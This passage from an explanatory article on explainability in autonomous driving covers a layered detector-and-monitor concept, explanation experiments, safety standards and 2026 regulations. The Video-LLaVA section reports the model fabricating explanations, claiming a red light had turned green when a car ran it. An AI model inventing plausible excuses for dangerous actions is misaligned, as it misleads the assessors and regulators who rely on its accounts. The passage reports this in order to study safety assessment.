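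The review compares this layering to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the next slice covers a hole in the one before it. This works only if the holes are in different places. If the detector and its monitor both learned from recordings with few cargo bikes, they may both miss the same cargo bike. A safety case based on SafeX would need tests of how often the layers fail together. The review has no such tests because SafeX is a concept, not a working system.

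The review is now partly out of date. It found few generative methods, but several current driving models generate reasoning traces. CW-Net, which uses a concept bottleneck, has since run in a robotaxi, and researchers have used heat maps to flag trajectories likely to end in a collision. The KAIST experiments on rewritten traces are close to the rigorous testing of auxiliary explanations that the review called for. None of these projects covers perception, planning and control together, as SafeX would.

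### Two experiments on explanations and safety

Atakishiyev and colleagues tried to show more directly how explanations could inform a safety assessment. They took six driving scenes, each 4 to 12 seconds long, and asked questions about them of Video-LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about videos. Three scenes came from real recordings and three from a simulator.

The model correctly answered ordinary questions about the three real scenes. It failed on all three simulated scenes, where the questions were harder or deliberately misleading. It reported a red traffic light where there was none, and when asked why a car was turning left, it invented a reason although the car was turning right. When a car drove through a red light, the model's explanation was that the light had turned green.

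The researchers chose the scenes and questions by hand. They also changed the type of question and the source of the video together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Even with three correct answers out of three, the error rate could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The failures are more informative, because a single one shows that the model can make up an excuse for a dangerous action.

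A more basic limitation is that Video-LLaVA wasn't driving any of the cars, so even its correct answers were an onlooker's account.

Atakishiyev and colleagues use the results to distinguish four combinations of right or wrong actions with right or wrong explanations. When the action is wrong but the explanation is correct, the explanation helps an assessor find the fault. The worst case is a wrong action with a wrong explanation, as in the red-light scene.

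Their second experiment reuses Cui and colleagues' study of a simulated car that had learned by trial and error to follow another vehicle. The car received five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the forward and sideways speeds of both vehicles. It could slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and it earned rewards for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding a collision. SHAP, the method behind the input scores in Omeiza's explainer, then estimated how much each number contributed to each decision.

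The distance and the two forward speeds mattered most for all three actions, and the sideways speeds hardly mattered. Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that developers could remove the sideways speeds to simplify the model. That might be a mistake in a real car, because sideways speed is an early sign that a vehicle is cutting in or a cyclist is swerving. It matters little while both vehicles stay in lane, and an input that matters only in rare emergencies can look unimportant when averaged over ordinary driving. The experiment shows how to generate a design idea, but it doesn't show that the idea makes driving safer, because the paper doesn't compare collisions with and without the two inputs.

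### What the technical standards ask

The main technical standards deal with explanation mostly as something engineers owe to an assessor.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. It grades risks from A to D and requires a safety case. Engineers trace each safety requirement through the design to a test. This is harder with a learned model because nobody can point to the part of a neural network that implements "yield to cyclists". The standard predates the current use of such models and doesn't require them to explain their decisions.

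ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any part failing. Braking for steam is an example, because the sensors and software worked as designed but weren't designed to recognise steam. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, the standard requires numerical acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard but doesn't set them for AI. An explanation can help engineers find the conditions that trigger a hazard, but they still need measurements to show that the system meets the target.

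When the 2024 review appeared, ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, was still in development and its scope was unclear. ISO published the specification that December. It sets out how to build a safety argument for an AI component, covering its data, training, testing and monitoring. Under the specification, explainability can support this argument but is not required of every model.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but the standard prescribes neither a type of model nor a pass mark for performance. The assessor has to understand the argument, so a company could meet the comprehensibility requirement with an opaque planner if it clearly explained how it tested the planner.

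### The law in late 2026

Laws on automated driving contain different duties that are easy to confuse. A duty to record requires keeping data, a duty to report requires giving certain facts to an authority, and a duty to explain requires giving reasons. A company could report that its car passed a school bus but not explain why.

| Where | Record | Report | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Data on automated driving | Critical events promptly, and trends periodically | The safety case, to the authority; the system's workings and limits, to users |
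| European Union | Automated-driving events | Data on safety in service | The general design and its handling of faults, before approval |
| Great Britain | Whatever the authorisation requires | Whatever the authorisation or an official notice requires | Answers from company staff, if officials call them to an interview |
| US, federal | No recorder specific to automated driving | Certain crashes | A narrative in crash reports, and answers in defect investigations |
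| California | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Collisions and, since July 2026, police notices of traffic violations | Evidence of effective corrections, if the regulator demands it to lift a restriction |
| China | Crash and automated-driving data | Serious crashes during road tests | The cause and a full analysis of such crashes |

The explanations that the duties in the table require come from the company. None of the duties requires a car to give reasons for an individual decision or to use an interpretable model.

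**United Nations.** The UN adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). It applies to a group of countries that includes the United States and China, but each must decide how to put it into national law. A parallel regulation, No. 185, isn't yet in force. It is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including EU members and Japan. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave these countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than one-fifth of them do.

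Both rules cover systems that do all the driving under set conditions, even if a person must sometimes take over. These systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have their safety management audited and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.

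*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, mentions the duty to explain the system to users. The duty concerns how the system works in general, so a clear manual might largely meet it. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would regulate vehicle AI through companies' internal processes instead of technical requirements for the models.

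**European Union.** A manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle must supply the documents listed in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They include an outline of the software architecture, the conditions that trigger a request to a remote operator, and a "general explanation of the main design provisions" for safe operation under faults and disturbances. The manufacturer must also state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. An amendment in March 2026 lifted the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

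The EU's AI Act leaves vehicles largely to vehicle law, but requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future approval rules. Under those requirements, systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, so it does not cover a car's decision to brake.

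**Great Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind an authorised vehicle is responsible for how it drives. Officials can demand information from the company and call named individuals to an interview, and it is a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information. The Act comes closest of these laws to a general duty to explain, but the duty falls on people rather than on the driving system. In 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for putting the full system in place.

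In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after deployment. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA did publish the draft UN rule for comment, asking in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), among other things, whether the rule's requirements were feasible and whether they conflicted with US standards.

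Companies must report certain crashes under a standing order. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew this requirement with changes that, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. In its comments on the UN draft, Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, asked for more detail in crash reports, such as whether a system failed or a remote operator helped. It also asked for the miles driven, without which it is hard to judge safety from the number of crashes.

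California, which issues its own permits, for years required companies to describe the causes of disengagements, when a test car's automated driving was switched off, in language a non-technical person could understand. A company could meet this requirement with a phrase such as "planner error", which identifies the part at fault but not why it failed.

At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national rule based on the draft global regulation, with more detailed provisions. China's 2021 rules for road tests already require an explanation directly, but only for vehicles in trials and only after harm has occurred. Once the authorities have determined who was responsible for a serious crash, the company must submit the cause and a complete analysis.

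### Interpretable models or measured performance

People who want approval to require interpretable models argue that testing has limits. The 30,000 encounters in the cyclist example support a claim about cyclists like those in the test, and a company that changes the planner may have to repeat the tests. An assessor who can read the planner's rule for cyclists can ask what the planner would do in an untested situation. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should come from interpretable models rather than opaque ones with explanations added. They also wrote that opaque systems could not be certified as safe at the time.

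The other side holds that safety depends on what the car does. Human drivers get their licences by passing a test, without an examination of how their brains reach decisions. If an opaque planner fails to yield once in 20,000 encounters and a readable one fails once in 10,000, banning the opaque planner doubles the failures. CW-Net's driving scores suggest that making a planner readable can worsen its driving much less than this, but giving concepts more influence over its successor's decisions meant losing a good deal of precision on a toy track.

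A law requiring interpretability would be hard to write. If it required only named concepts, a company could comply with concepts that leak other information or are wrong most of the time. If it required a model simple enough to read in full, it might exclude every system able to drive in a city. It would be more useful to require companies to support specific claims about their systems. For example, a company that relies on its planner to respond to cyclists would have to show that it does so by removing cyclists from replayed scenes. This test works on any model, whether or not people can read it.

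Measuring performance has a similar problem, because someone has to choose what to measure. NCC Group's *Goal based regulation*, a paper from a security consultancy, reports criticism that disengagement counts are almost meaningless, since they depend on where a company tests and when its drivers take over. It also warns that companies may pick favourable data if they can simply claim to be safer than a human. Consumer Reports similarly objects that nobody can check a comparison with the UN's "competent and careful human driver" without objective criteria. In its survey of 2,130 US adults, 59 per cent strongly supported a "vision test" of whether automated cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human would. A car could pass this kind of performance test without explaining anything.

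The UN rules are closer to the performance side because they let the manufacturer choose the model. But they also require a safety argument, and if the planner is opaque, that argument has to rest on something other than the company's confidence in it. Consumer Reports asks for independent assessment so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". To check the cyclist claim, an independent assessor would need to run the planner with the backup switched off, on scenes the company hadn't chosen.
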